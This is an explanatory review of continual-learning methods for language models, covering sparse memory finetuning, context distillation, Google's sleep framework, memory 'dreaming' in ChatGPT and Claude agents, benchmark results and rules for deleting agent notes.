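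These tests covered factual questions, and *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* acknowledges that looking up documents is the natural solution for those today. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to pretrained language models and again found little forgetting. In its tests, full fine-tuning learned less and severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Choosing slots by KL divergence instead of TF-IDF improved retention when the new material gave only a weak training signal, though the balance between learning and retention varied by task. Neither paper establishes that a skill, as opposed to a fact, can be stored in a handful of slots.

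### Distilling a context into weights

The methods so far assume that the developer has suitable training examples, but an assistant's recent experience usually consists of notes and transcripts. Context distillation uses these for training by teaching the model to respond without a note as it would with the note in its context.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies this set-up to demonstrations. Only the teacher sees a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each token. Because the student writes the answers, the data is on-policy, which earlier experiments linked to less forgetting. The method also needs no checker to score answers. According to Behrouz and colleagues, it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

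Cartridges (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2025) store what a model learns from a long document in a compact key-value cache instead of in its weights. The model generates training material about the document, and training on this material adjusts the cache, which then stands in for the document. Because the weights don't change, learning one document cannot overwrite another. The operator has to store the caches and load the right one, as with written notes, but people can't read a cache.

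A teacher with extra information can also train a student to express too little uncertainty. Kim and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Behrouz and colleagues, studied maths training in which the teacher saw detailed information about the solution. The student learned to express less uncertainty while reasoning. It improved quickly on the kind of problem it trained on, but its performance on other material fell by as much as 40 per cent, across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. This seems a real danger for the studio. The assistant has no reason to express doubt about the format when it can see the hospital's note, and a student that learns to respond with the same confidence may stop asking which client an invoice is for.

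### Blocks that update at different rates

In an ordinary language model, attention, which relates words in the context to one another, changes with every token and loses everything when the context ends. The feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, stop changing when training ends. Google's Nested Learning work, which Behrouz and Mirrokni presented in November 2025, changes the architecture to cover the range between these extremes. Its "continuum memory system" is a chain of feedforward blocks that each update at their own rate.

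A block's frequency is the number of updates it makes for each update of the slowest block. If the slowest block updates every 10,000 tokens, a block that updates every 1,000 tokens has a frequency of 10. Between updates, a block accumulates gradients from the text that passes through it.

Hope, the prototype of this design, adds the chain to a memory module that stores information according to how surprising it is. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports that versions with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, narrowly beat several comparable designs on language modelling and reasoning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve forgetting but suggested that spreading updates over several time scales could reduce interference.

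Hope passes knowledge from blocks that update often to blocks that update less often while it runs. Behrouz and colleagues think this only postpones forgetting, because the model still has to fit everything into the same number of weights. The risk is greatest when all the blocks update at once, which happens every 10,000 tokens if they update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens.

### The consolidation stage of the sleep framework

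The sleep framework, which Behrouz and colleagues first posted in September 2025, adds an offline step that saves a block's knowledge before the block changes. A second stage, "dreaming", trains the model on examples it generates, but most of the experiments on forgetting don't include this stage.

In one example, a model has a fast block that updates every 1,000 tokens and a slower one that updates every 10,000. Each is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains several small networks and a router that chooses which to use for each token. The fast block also holds temporary low-rank experts from earlier sleeps. After 1,000 tokens, the model stops taking input.

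The system first computes the fast block's new weights from the accumulated gradients, without applying them. The current model, with the fast block's old weights and temporary experts, serves as the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and none of its temporary experts, but has one extra low-rank expert in the slower block. Training changes only this extra expert, until the student's outputs match the teacher's. The expert therefore learns what the model would otherwise lose through the update. The system then applies the fast block's new weights, clears its temporary experts and switches on the new expert.

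The order matters because the teacher has to be the model as it was before the update. If the system applied the new weights first, the knowledge it was meant to preserve might already be gone. The extra expert corresponds to w3 in the three-weight model, since it absorbs the change while the older weights of the slower block stay fixed. Answers can still change, for example if the router sends a request about the school's invoices to the new expert.

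No outside data is available during sleep, so the teacher writes the training text. The distillation loss averages the divergence between teacher and student over two kinds of text:

loss = (1 − λ) · (divergence on the teacher's text) + λ · (divergence on the student's text).

This λ is a mixing share between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty strength above. The second term makes the training partly on-policy.

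Behrouz and colleagues found that distillation alone left the student with the knowledge but poor at using it, so they added an imitation reward. The system cuts a text by the teacher at a random point, the student writes a continuation, and the reward compares this with the original:

r = γ · r_sem + (1 − γ) · r_abs.

The first part, r_sem, is 1 if a separate, fixed model classifies the two texts as having the same meaning and 0 if not. The second, r_abs, measures similarity of wording. It is 1 minus the ratio of token edits (insertions, deletions and replacements) needed to turn one text into the other to the length of the longer text, and it drops to 0 when the number of edits exceeds a threshold.

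Suppose the teacher wrote "put the PO number first", and count each word as a token. The continuation "put the PO number last" needs one edit out of five, so its wording scores 0.8, although it is wrong. "The PO number goes first" needs two edits and scores only 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the wrong version gets 0.4 in total and the right one 0.8. The final objective combines the two kinds of training on text the student writes:

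(1 − α) · reward − α · divergence,

with α setting the balance between them.

This training relies on text that the teacher happens to produce, so it could miss a rare fact. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's post describes consolidation as selective, with no requirement to copy every detail. Leaving out small talk is reasonable, but the hospital's rule could be left out in the same way.

### Results without dreaming

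The experiments closest to the problem of forgetting use class-incremental learning, in which a model is given a few categories at a time and must eventually choose among all of them. Behrouz and colleagues used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and three datasets: CLINC (150 kinds of user request), Banking (77 kinds of customer query) and DBpedia (70 categories of encyclopaedia entry). The sleep version of Hope had the highest accuracy on all three, ahead of elastic weight consolidation, examples placed in the context, a method with a separate external learner, and Hope without the distillation step. The paper shows these results in charts rather than tables, so the size of the gains is harder to cite precisely than the ranking.

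In a second experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training, into English. When they learned each language separately, the sleep versions did at least as well as a model given the material in its context. When they learned one after the other, the ordinary model lost most of what it had gained, while a version with three consolidation stages came close to its single-language scores. Versions with one or two stages fell in between. Supervised fine-tuning and Cartridges each caused enough forgetting to score below the ordinary model on at least one language. The experiment covered only two languages, though, and an assistant would go through far more updates in a month.

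In the long-context tests, models answered questions about scientific papers and fictional patient records, and retrieved several facts hidden in a long text. The sleep versions did better than models given the same material in context, and better than Cartridges and DuoAttention, an efficient method for handling long contexts. Results improved with more consolidation stages. They got worse when the slowest block was updated more often, which fits the theory that some part of the model should change very little.

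News coverage focused on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through extremely long texts. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* reported that the sleep version performed almost perfectly at 10 million tokens, ahead of GPT-4 and Titans, an earlier Google design. Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned the small models on the benchmark, but not GPT-4. Without fine-tuning, all the small models, including the sleep version, did much worse. The comparison with Titans is fairer because Titans was also fine-tuned. It performed similarly to the sleep version up to about a million tokens, then deteriorated sharply.

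### The sleep schedule, the architecture and the costs

Much of this could in principle come from Hope itself rather than from sleep. The class-incremental tests are the best evidence that sleep adds something, because they include Hope without the distillation step. The long-context tests separate the two less well because Behrouz and colleagues treat the number of sleep stages and the number of memory levels as the same setting, so a version that sleeps in more stages also has a deeper chain of blocks.

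A test on facts from short passages suggests that consolidation accounts for only a modest part of the framework's accuracy on that task. With dreaming included, a standard two-level model answered 48.1 per cent of questions correctly after learning a single passage and 44.3 per cent after learning 200. With four levels, the figures were 48.9 and 46.2 per cent, gains of 0.8 and 1.9 points. Without dreaming, accuracy was 35.7 and 36.2 per cent, only 2.3 and 4.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

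Competition maths is the only area where the paper tests the components of consolidation separately, using Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. In on-policy self-distillation, only the teacher sees a verified solution.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 | 61.4 |
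| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 | 61.9 |
| GRPO | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 | 63.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 | 63.0 |
| Self-distillation with added capacity | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| Sleep without imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| Sleep without added capacity | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 | 63.7 |
| Sleep, consolidation only | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 64.8 |

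Adding capacity raises the average score by about 1 point, and the imitation reward raises it by about 1.5. These differences are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 2.6-point lead over self-distillation on the 2024 papers is less than one problem. The larger problem is that capacity was added to help the model keep its other knowledge, and these scores only measure how well it learned maths.

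A more convincing test would give an ordinary model and a Hope model the same extra weights and the same amount of training, run each with and without scheduled sleeps, and measure old skills after every update. It would also use messier material, such as conversations with users. Search Engine Journal notes that the new facts in Google's experiments came from documents, not from such conversations, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

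The added weights take up little memory at first. In a model whose internal representations have 4,096 numbers, a low-rank expert of width 64 has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights. Clearing the temporary experts limits growth in the faster blocks, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to. If a block that updates every 1,000 tokens feeds directly into the slowest one, a million tokens of use will produce 1,000 experts, or about 524 million weights in a single layer. The experiments used only five added blocks of width 64, so they provide little evidence about growth on that scale. In practice the developer builds the spare experts into the model beforehand and keeps them switched off, so they can run out. The system would then have to merge, delete or overwrite experts, and forgetting would again be a problem.

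Sleep also takes computing time. For the same number of training steps, supervised fine-tuning was four times as efficient. Behrouz and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is the time needed to reach a given score, and on the three maths tests fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to match their method. That is a fair answer for a developer who wants better maths scores, but it doesn't show how much computing time a nightly sleep would take for an assistant with a day's worth of notes, many of which might not be worth learning.

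### Offline computation without new long-term weights

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of offline computation more directly. The model's fast weights are in state-space blocks, layers that carry a fixed-size running summary from one token to the next. During sleep, before clearing its cache, the model goes over the accumulated context N times and updates these weights with a rule it learned during training, so there is no separate round of fine-tuning.

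The number of passes, N, can change while the rest of the design stays the same. More passes improved performance on a maths reasoning task and on artificial tasks such as following chains of links through a graph, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. The extra passes happen during sleep, so the model takes no longer to answer afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that spending more time reprocessing a context can help without making the model larger.

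Lee and colleagues' method addresses a different need from Google's framework. It is meant to let a model keep working on a long task after its context has grown too large to hold. Its fast weights can do that for the studio's long Monday session without changing the knowledge in the rest of the network. But they have a fixed size, so if they had to retain Monday's rule through weeks of other clients' invoices, new material would again compete with old for space.

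## How do deployed agents reorganise their written memory between sessions?

Commercial assistants that consolidate their memory mostly do so by rewriting the model's notes rather than changing its weights. These assistants are often agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a file system. An agent saves notes while it works, and a background job rewrites them into a tidier set between sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic both call this job "dreaming". Google's sleep framework also has a "dreaming" stage, but that stage changes the weights.

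### One background run

On Friday night, the studio's assistant has its memory file and the transcripts of the week's five sessions. The first step in reorganising the memory is to select what to read. The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Anthropic's version reads one memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions.

The model then looks for repetitions and contradictions. When two notes conflict, as the March note and Monday's rule do, the transcripts can help settle which is right, because Monday's transcript contains the employee's own instruction. Transcripts can also reveal preferences that the agent never wrote down. If the employee deleted the same line of small print in three separate sessions, each deletion may have looked like a one-off, and the model could recognise the preference only by reading all three transcripts.

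The model then rewrites the file. The new version includes the merged hospital entry and the preference about small print, and leaves out what the model judges to be outdated. The rules for what to leave out vary between systems.

The last step is saving the reorganised memory. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of third-party technical notes, describes Anthropic's job as non-destructive because it produces a new store and never modifies the one it read. The developer attaches the new store to later sessions, and can have a person review it first. If the assistant starts putting PO numbers on the school's invoices the following week, the studio can go back to the old store.

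Dreaming doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting in the network. But it can lose a fact by leaving it out of the new file.

Dreaming also differs from compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so that it can continue the same task in a fresh context. Dreaming works on finished sessions and can combine several of them.

### Sleep-time compute

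According to a1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”*, Anthropic credits researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley with the idea of using a model's idle time in this way. In their paper, *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin and colleagues note that an agent often has the relevant material, such as a set of documents, well before anyone asks about it. They had the model reason about the material in advance, anticipate likely questions and write down results that would help answer them.

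The studio's assistant could use the night to total each client's invoices by quarter. If someone asks in the morning which client spent the most in spring, the model compares a few totals instead of adding up hundreds of invoices. *Claude Dreaming AI Agent记忆整理机制深度研究* (2026), an unsigned analysis of Anthropic's feature, gives the paper's main results as a fivefold reduction in the computing needed at answer time and accuracy gains of 13 to 18 per cent.

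The reduction doesn't include the work done overnight. That work is worthwhile if several people ask about the same material, or if a quick answer justifies the extra computation. It also has to anticipate the right questions. Quarterly totals, for example, don't help someone who wants to know which invoices the client paid late. Lin and colleagues found that their method helped most when the questions were easy to predict from the material.

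Dreaming has the additional problem that a memory file may contain notes that were wrong from the start or have since become wrong, whereas the documents in a sleep-time experiment stay true while the model studies them.

### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's main concern is notes that go out of date. *Dreaming*, its 4 June 2026 announcement of a new version of ChatGPT's memory, describes two earlier versions. The first, from April 2024, wrote "saved memories" during a conversation, usually when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember that". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that drew on the chat history to supplement the saved memories. The 2026 version relies on the background process alone.

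OpenAI wants its memory systems to carry useful facts into later chats, follow the user's preferences, and stay current as time passes. It compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on each aim and reports that the newest is better at recalling facts and applying preferences, and shows "a substantial lift" on questions whose answer depends on the date.

The last aim is the best reason for a background job. A note that a user is going to Singapore in July will be wrong in August, even if the user has said nothing to contradict it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has returned home and wants dinner, but a model with a stale note suggests places in Singapore that are open at five in the morning. Dreaming can change the note to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, which remains true.

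OpenAI designed these tests around the behaviour it wanted from its own product. They also compare complete systems, so a better score could come partly from how the model uses a memory during the chat. OpenAI says it has cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. That reduction is in the background job, whereas the fivefold reduction in *Sleep-time Compute* is in the computing used when the model answers.

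Users can see a summary of the main things ChatGPT has stored about them, correct or dismiss details, and say which topics it should bring up. They can also ask the model for more detail in a chat. A mistake that the summary leaves out is presumably harder to notice than one in the studio's plain text file.

### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced this developer feature on 6 May 2026, at a conference for people who build software with Claude. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews sessions and memory stores, finds patterns and curates the notes. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

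One job can read material from several agents, so it can find patterns that no single agent could. Anthropic's examples are recurring mistakes, working methods that several agents have converged on, and preferences shared across a team. If the studio ran one assistant for invoices and another for client emails, the job might find that both kept failing to open the same type of file. Anthropic's dreaming is closer to maintaining a team's working manual than ChatGPT's, which is mostly about learning about one person.

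The evidence that came with the launch was thin. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. Harvey ran the tests itself, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 2 to 12 per cent or from 15 to 90 per cent.

### What a model chooses to write down

Six months later, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reported experiments on its own models. It distinguishes four layers of memory: session logs, notes, larger structures such as wikis, and a small amount of text that the software puts into every new session. The experiments used different models, documents and marking schemes, so their results can't be combined into an overall ranking of memory methods, as *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum,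 points out.

A model writes notes during a session, before dreaming, and their quality depends on how well it judges what will be useful later. It has to make that judgement too early. Anthropic studied this with the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a map and earns badges by defeating a series of opponents. Each model had a folder that it could read from and write to as it played.

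By about step 10,000, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had ten files and four badges. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* reports that Sonnet 3.7's files contained almost 978,000 characters and Fable 5's about 43,400.

Sonnet 3.7 opened a file for almost every battle, object and character it came across. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, these files kept going out of date as the game changed. The model spent more and more effort on them. At around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game.

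Fable 5 left its money and position out of its notes because the screen already showed them. It wrote down the plans, routes and rules it had worked out, which would otherwise have been lost when the session ended. One file served as a dashboard, with the current goal and the model's own instructions for using its memory. A later model, Opus 5.5, kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

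The comparison doesn't show that shorter notes caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a much newer model and would probably have played better however its notes were organised. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also notes that the comparison rests on one game per model, as described by the company that made both. The 17 steps without a move are more direct evidence, since the model was plainly spending time on its notes that it could have spent playing.

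Even a compact note can be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then recorded a rule to change the timing after three failures. But catches in this game depend heavily on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak support for the rule. A consolidation job that checked the note against the log would confirm the events it describes, and might keep the note.

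### The effect of note-taking rules

Anthropic also tested the models on a database task from Continual Learning Bench (described at the end of this section). Claude answered a series of questions by querying an unfamiliar database. After each answer, it was shown the correct one and could save notes. Each question began a new session, and only the notes carried over. Ideally, the model would record a mistake, form a hypothesis about its cause, test it and save the result as a rule.

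Sonnet 4.6 stopped at forming hypotheses and left untested guesses in scattered files. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into a reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process, usually recording a rule with the reason to trust it.

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on this task with memory and 0.655 without it. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

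The researchers then added rules for taking notes, one at a time. When they told the models to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of having a memory. Sonnet 4.6 lost less, according to a1.ro. The rule probably hurt performance because it discards confirmed answers. An assistant that recorded only the invoices the hospital had rejected would know what to avoid but would have no example of an invoice the hospital accepted.

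Other instructions helped the weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, a great deal. Without prompting, it read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Anthropic now gives its newest models only brief guidance and leaves the details to them. That seems reasonable on this evidence, though not every rule does harm. Telling a model to read its notes before answering makes sure that it uses them, without restricting what it may learn as "record only failures" does.

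### Correcting a false note

The Mt. Moon experiment tested dreaming itself. Mt. Moon is a cave system in *Pokémon Red* with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A player who steps off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the mountain and can't climb back up the ledge.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, as a landmark. The building is at the western entrance to Mt. Moon, but Claude recorded it as being on the east side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later, it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it attributed its new position to having walked too far west on the far side of the mountain.

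With the false note in its memory, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop going in circles and received an automatic reply to continue. It then retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, the next destination.

The researchers ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the session's log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back to the mountain and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*.

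This is good evidence that dreaming can correct a false belief that the model would otherwise keep acting on. It is little evidence of how often dreaming does so, because the researchers chose a folder that they knew contained an error and describe only one run with each version of the note. The correction also needed a log of what had happened in the game. If the studio's assistant had kept only a summary of Monday's conversation that applied the hospital's rule to all clients, the job would have had nothing to compare the summary with.

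Rereading the logs also costs money and uses energy, so an operator can't have the model recheck every note every night. Qubit reports that the researchers suggest more frequent checks for notes that go out of date easily or that the model uses a lot.

### Building a wiki from 350,000 files

Dreaming can also produce new documents, such as a wiki of linked pages that helps a model navigate a large collection. Anthropic tried this with the internal files of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, about 210 times what fits in a two-million-token context.

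Agents running Opus 5 explored the files over 128 dreaming sessions. They wrote wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the sources. Each session built on earlier ones, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the files and marked the answers against a list of criteria. Using the wiki alone, Claude met 13 per cent of the criteria after two sessions and 48 per cent after 128.

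Ordinary search scored 53 per cent, better than the finished wiki. Using both gave the best result, 61 per cent, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. With 25 questions, an 8-point gain is about two questions' worth of criteria, so it could easily be larger or smaller on another set.

The tokens used to build the wiki matter too. Suppose each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, a figure invented for illustration. The total would be 64 million tokens, and saving 20,000 per question would recover them after 3,200 questions. A busy software company might ask that many in a few weeks, but the design studio probably never would. If the wiki also led to better answers, it could be worth building after far fewer questions.

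Other tests with legal documents suggest when a wiki helps. Anthropic used LAB, a benchmark from Harvey, with papers from company mergers. On 24 questions, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87 per cent with the wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. On another task, where searching a single document could usually find the information needed for marks, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which hardly saves any reading because it is nearly twice as long as its sources.

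The instructions for building a wiki also affected how useful it was. In a simulated acquisition, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table, overwrote one another's work and left terms out. A briefing based on that wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts the markers were looking for (72 per cent). The researchers then had Claude examine the failures, revise its instructions and rebuild the wiki. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word, and coverage improved. These changes are sensible and may well help elsewhere, but Claude worked them out from its failures on the same task.

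A model may still not look up the right page, so some systems load their most important notes into every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, an index to the rest of its notes. But a mistake in those lines affects every session, and according to Claude Code's documentation, models follow long instruction files less reliably. Much of dreaming at this level therefore involves keeping the file short by moving details elsewhere and leaving links to them.

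### Training the model that consolidates

In these products, the model that tidies the notes follows prewritten instructions. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) instead trains this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well the agent performs afterwards.

In the studio example, a consolidator could write several versions of the hospital entry, and the assistant could prepare a batch of invoices with each. The reward would depend on how many invoices were correct. An entry that omitted the word "hospital" might look tidy, but it would cause errors in the school's invoices and earn a low reward. Training would then make the consolidator more likely to keep the client's name. Nobody would have to decide beforehand what a good note looks like, which is an advantage because the rule of recording only failures worked so badly.

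However, this kind of reward encourages the consolidator to keep a fact only if later tasks require it. The hospital's PO number changes every quarter, so if all the practice invoices come from the same quarter, the consolidator could drop the reminder to check the number without losing any reward. The assistant would then do well in training but make mistakes once the number changed. The reward also arrives late and depends on many other things the agent does, so it is hard to tell which sentence in a note contributed to it. This training changes the consolidator's weights, but the knowledge passed to the next session is still text that people can read.

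### Comparison with keeping the full history

A developer could also skip consolidation and keep the agent's full history in its context. *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark led by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Snorkel AI, can be used to compare the two approaches. It has 301 tasks in six sequences of related tasks, the longest of which has 120. In one sequence, an agent fixes a series of faults in the same software project. In others, it forecasts furniture sales or plays poker against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy.

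The benchmark reports a score for performance, called reward, and a separate measure of learning:

gain = (reward when the system carries its state forward) − (reward when the same system resets before every task).

Suppose one invoice assistant gets 90 per cent right with its memory and 88 per cent with the memory wiped between tasks, a gain of 2 points. Another gets 70 per cent with memory and 50 per cent without, a gain of 20 points. The studio would prefer the first assistant, although the second is learning far more from its work. The benchmark combines the six sequences by scaling each result against a reference ceiling and averaging the scaled results.

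In the table, "full history" means the model keeps its earlier tasks in context. Mem0 is a memory product that extracts facts and retrieves them later, and ACE maintains a growing set of written strategies. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
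| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 0.132 | 0.182 | $31.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Full history | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Notepad | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13.32 |

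The benchmark's main finding is that keeping the full history beat the dedicated memory systems. This holds on reward for both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 cost almost exactly as much as the full history. Its gain was higher than the full history's, so its lower reward must come from a weaker starting point. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the notepad was ahead on both reward and gain. The finding is therefore mainly about which set-up performs best, and it doesn't show that memory systems learn less.

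Notes are at a disadvantage to a full record on sequences of this length. A model that keeps everything can return to a detail from the third poker hand when it becomes relevant at the fiftieth, but a model that writes notes has that detail only if it wrote it down before its relevance was clear. Keeping everything helps only while the record fits in the context and the model can still use it well. The Stainless files were far too large for that, so the realistic alternative to a wiki was search.

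Later results weaken the finding but don't overturn it. Sonnet 4.6, which did clearly worse with a notepad than with its full history, also often failed to read its notes in Anthropic's study. Newer models take better notes and consult them more reliably, so the gap may have narrowed. On the database task, memory raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by 0.183 and 0.189. But these figures come from the models' developer and cover only one of the six sequences. They also compare written memory with no memory, so testing whether notes now work as well as the full history would require running the newer models with their full history too.

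Better note-taking can't solve the problem of an agent failing to retrieve the right note. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework tested on Continual-ARC, a newer benchmark built around recurring puzzles. The framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it picked six memory entries before it had seen the task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have been, so the agent would have lacked the rule about three-quarters of the time no matter who wrote the notes.

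Adding notes without revising the old ones may be worse than having no memory. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 afterwards, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

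## What should a learning system delete, and what does deletion cost?

An agent that never deletes anything accumulates notes that are trivial, out of date or wrong. *FSFM* (2026) mentions greetings, repeated questions and harmful content planted by attackers. Each extra note also takes up storage and adds to what the agent has to search. But according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026), most work on agent memory has focused on writing and reading notes rather than removing them.

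### Choosing which notes to delete

The simplest rule is to delete notes by age. In the studio's memory file, this would have removed the March note about putting the date first, which was wrong by October, but also a March note of the hospital's address, which was still right. This rule works best for facts that expire on a known date, such as a PO number that changes every quarter.

Deletion by use removes notes that the agent hasn't retrieved for a while. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts a version from an earlier system called MemoryBank, which gives each note a retention value of

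R = e^(−t/S),

where t is the number of days since the last use and S is the note's strength. Strength starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use, and the system deletes notes whose retention falls below a threshold. A note with a strength of 5 has a retention of about 0.25 after a week without use and 0.002 after a month. The companion system's tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence on how well the rule works. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible curve, the Weibull form, which can also keep a note's value high for some time before it drops.

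Deleting by measured usefulness means scoring each note by how well tasks went when the agent used it. This comes closest to what the studio cares about, but something has to judge how each task went, and a note needs several uses before its average score is very informative.

Merging duplicates can also lose information, though it seems safer because two notes with the same content need only one copy. Software usually finds duplicates by turning each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. "Hospital: PO number on first line" and "School: PO number on last line" may look very similar by this measure, but merging them would lose where the number goes for each.

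### A worked example

Suppose the studio's assistant also orders lunch for client meetings. It gives each note an importance from 1 to 10 and deletes any note that scores below 1 on

score = importance × 2^(−days since last use / 30).

The score halves for every 30 days a note goes unused. A note that one client has a severe nut allergy has an importance of 9, but the assistant last used it 120 days ago, when the client last came to lunch. Its score is 9 × 2^(−4), or about 0.56, so the assistant deletes it. A note that the studio's owner likes soup has an importance of 3, but the assistant used it today, so it scores 3 and the assistant keeps it.

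Under this formula, the system eventually deletes any unused note, even one it will need later. Higher importance only delays the deletion. The allergy note lasts 95 days without use, and a note with the maximum importance of 10 lasts just under 100 days. A note would need an importance of about 4,600 to last a year.

Retrieval failures make this worse. If the assistant orders lunch for the client and its search misses the allergy note, the note counts as unused even though it was needed. This could happen often. The puzzle-solving agent Lorica describes, for example, usually failed to retrieve the rule it needed.

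One fix is to pin a note, which exempts it from automatic deletion. This works well for a few notes, such as those about allergies, but somebody has to recognise which notes need it. Pinned notes should still be correctable, or the assistant could keep a false one permanently.

Another fix is to score each note by multiplying the harm of not having it by the chance of needing it. Suppose the studio rates the harm at 1,000 for the allergy note and 3 for the soup note. It estimates the chance as 2^(−days since last use / 30), with a minimum of 0.01. After 120 days without use, the allergy note scores 62.5, and it never drops below 10. The soup note falls below 1 after 48 days without use. Without the minimum, even the allergy note would fall below 1 after about 300 unused days.

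*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that removing a needed note raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points across three models. This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose questions that depended on the note. Distorting the note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points, which is more informative. A bad merge can therefore do almost as much harm as a deletion, and it leaves behind a note that looks usable.

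Because any rule will sometimes delete the wrong thing, *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making deletion auditable and reversible where possible. The studio could, for example, move old notes to an archive that the assistant doesn't normally search.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

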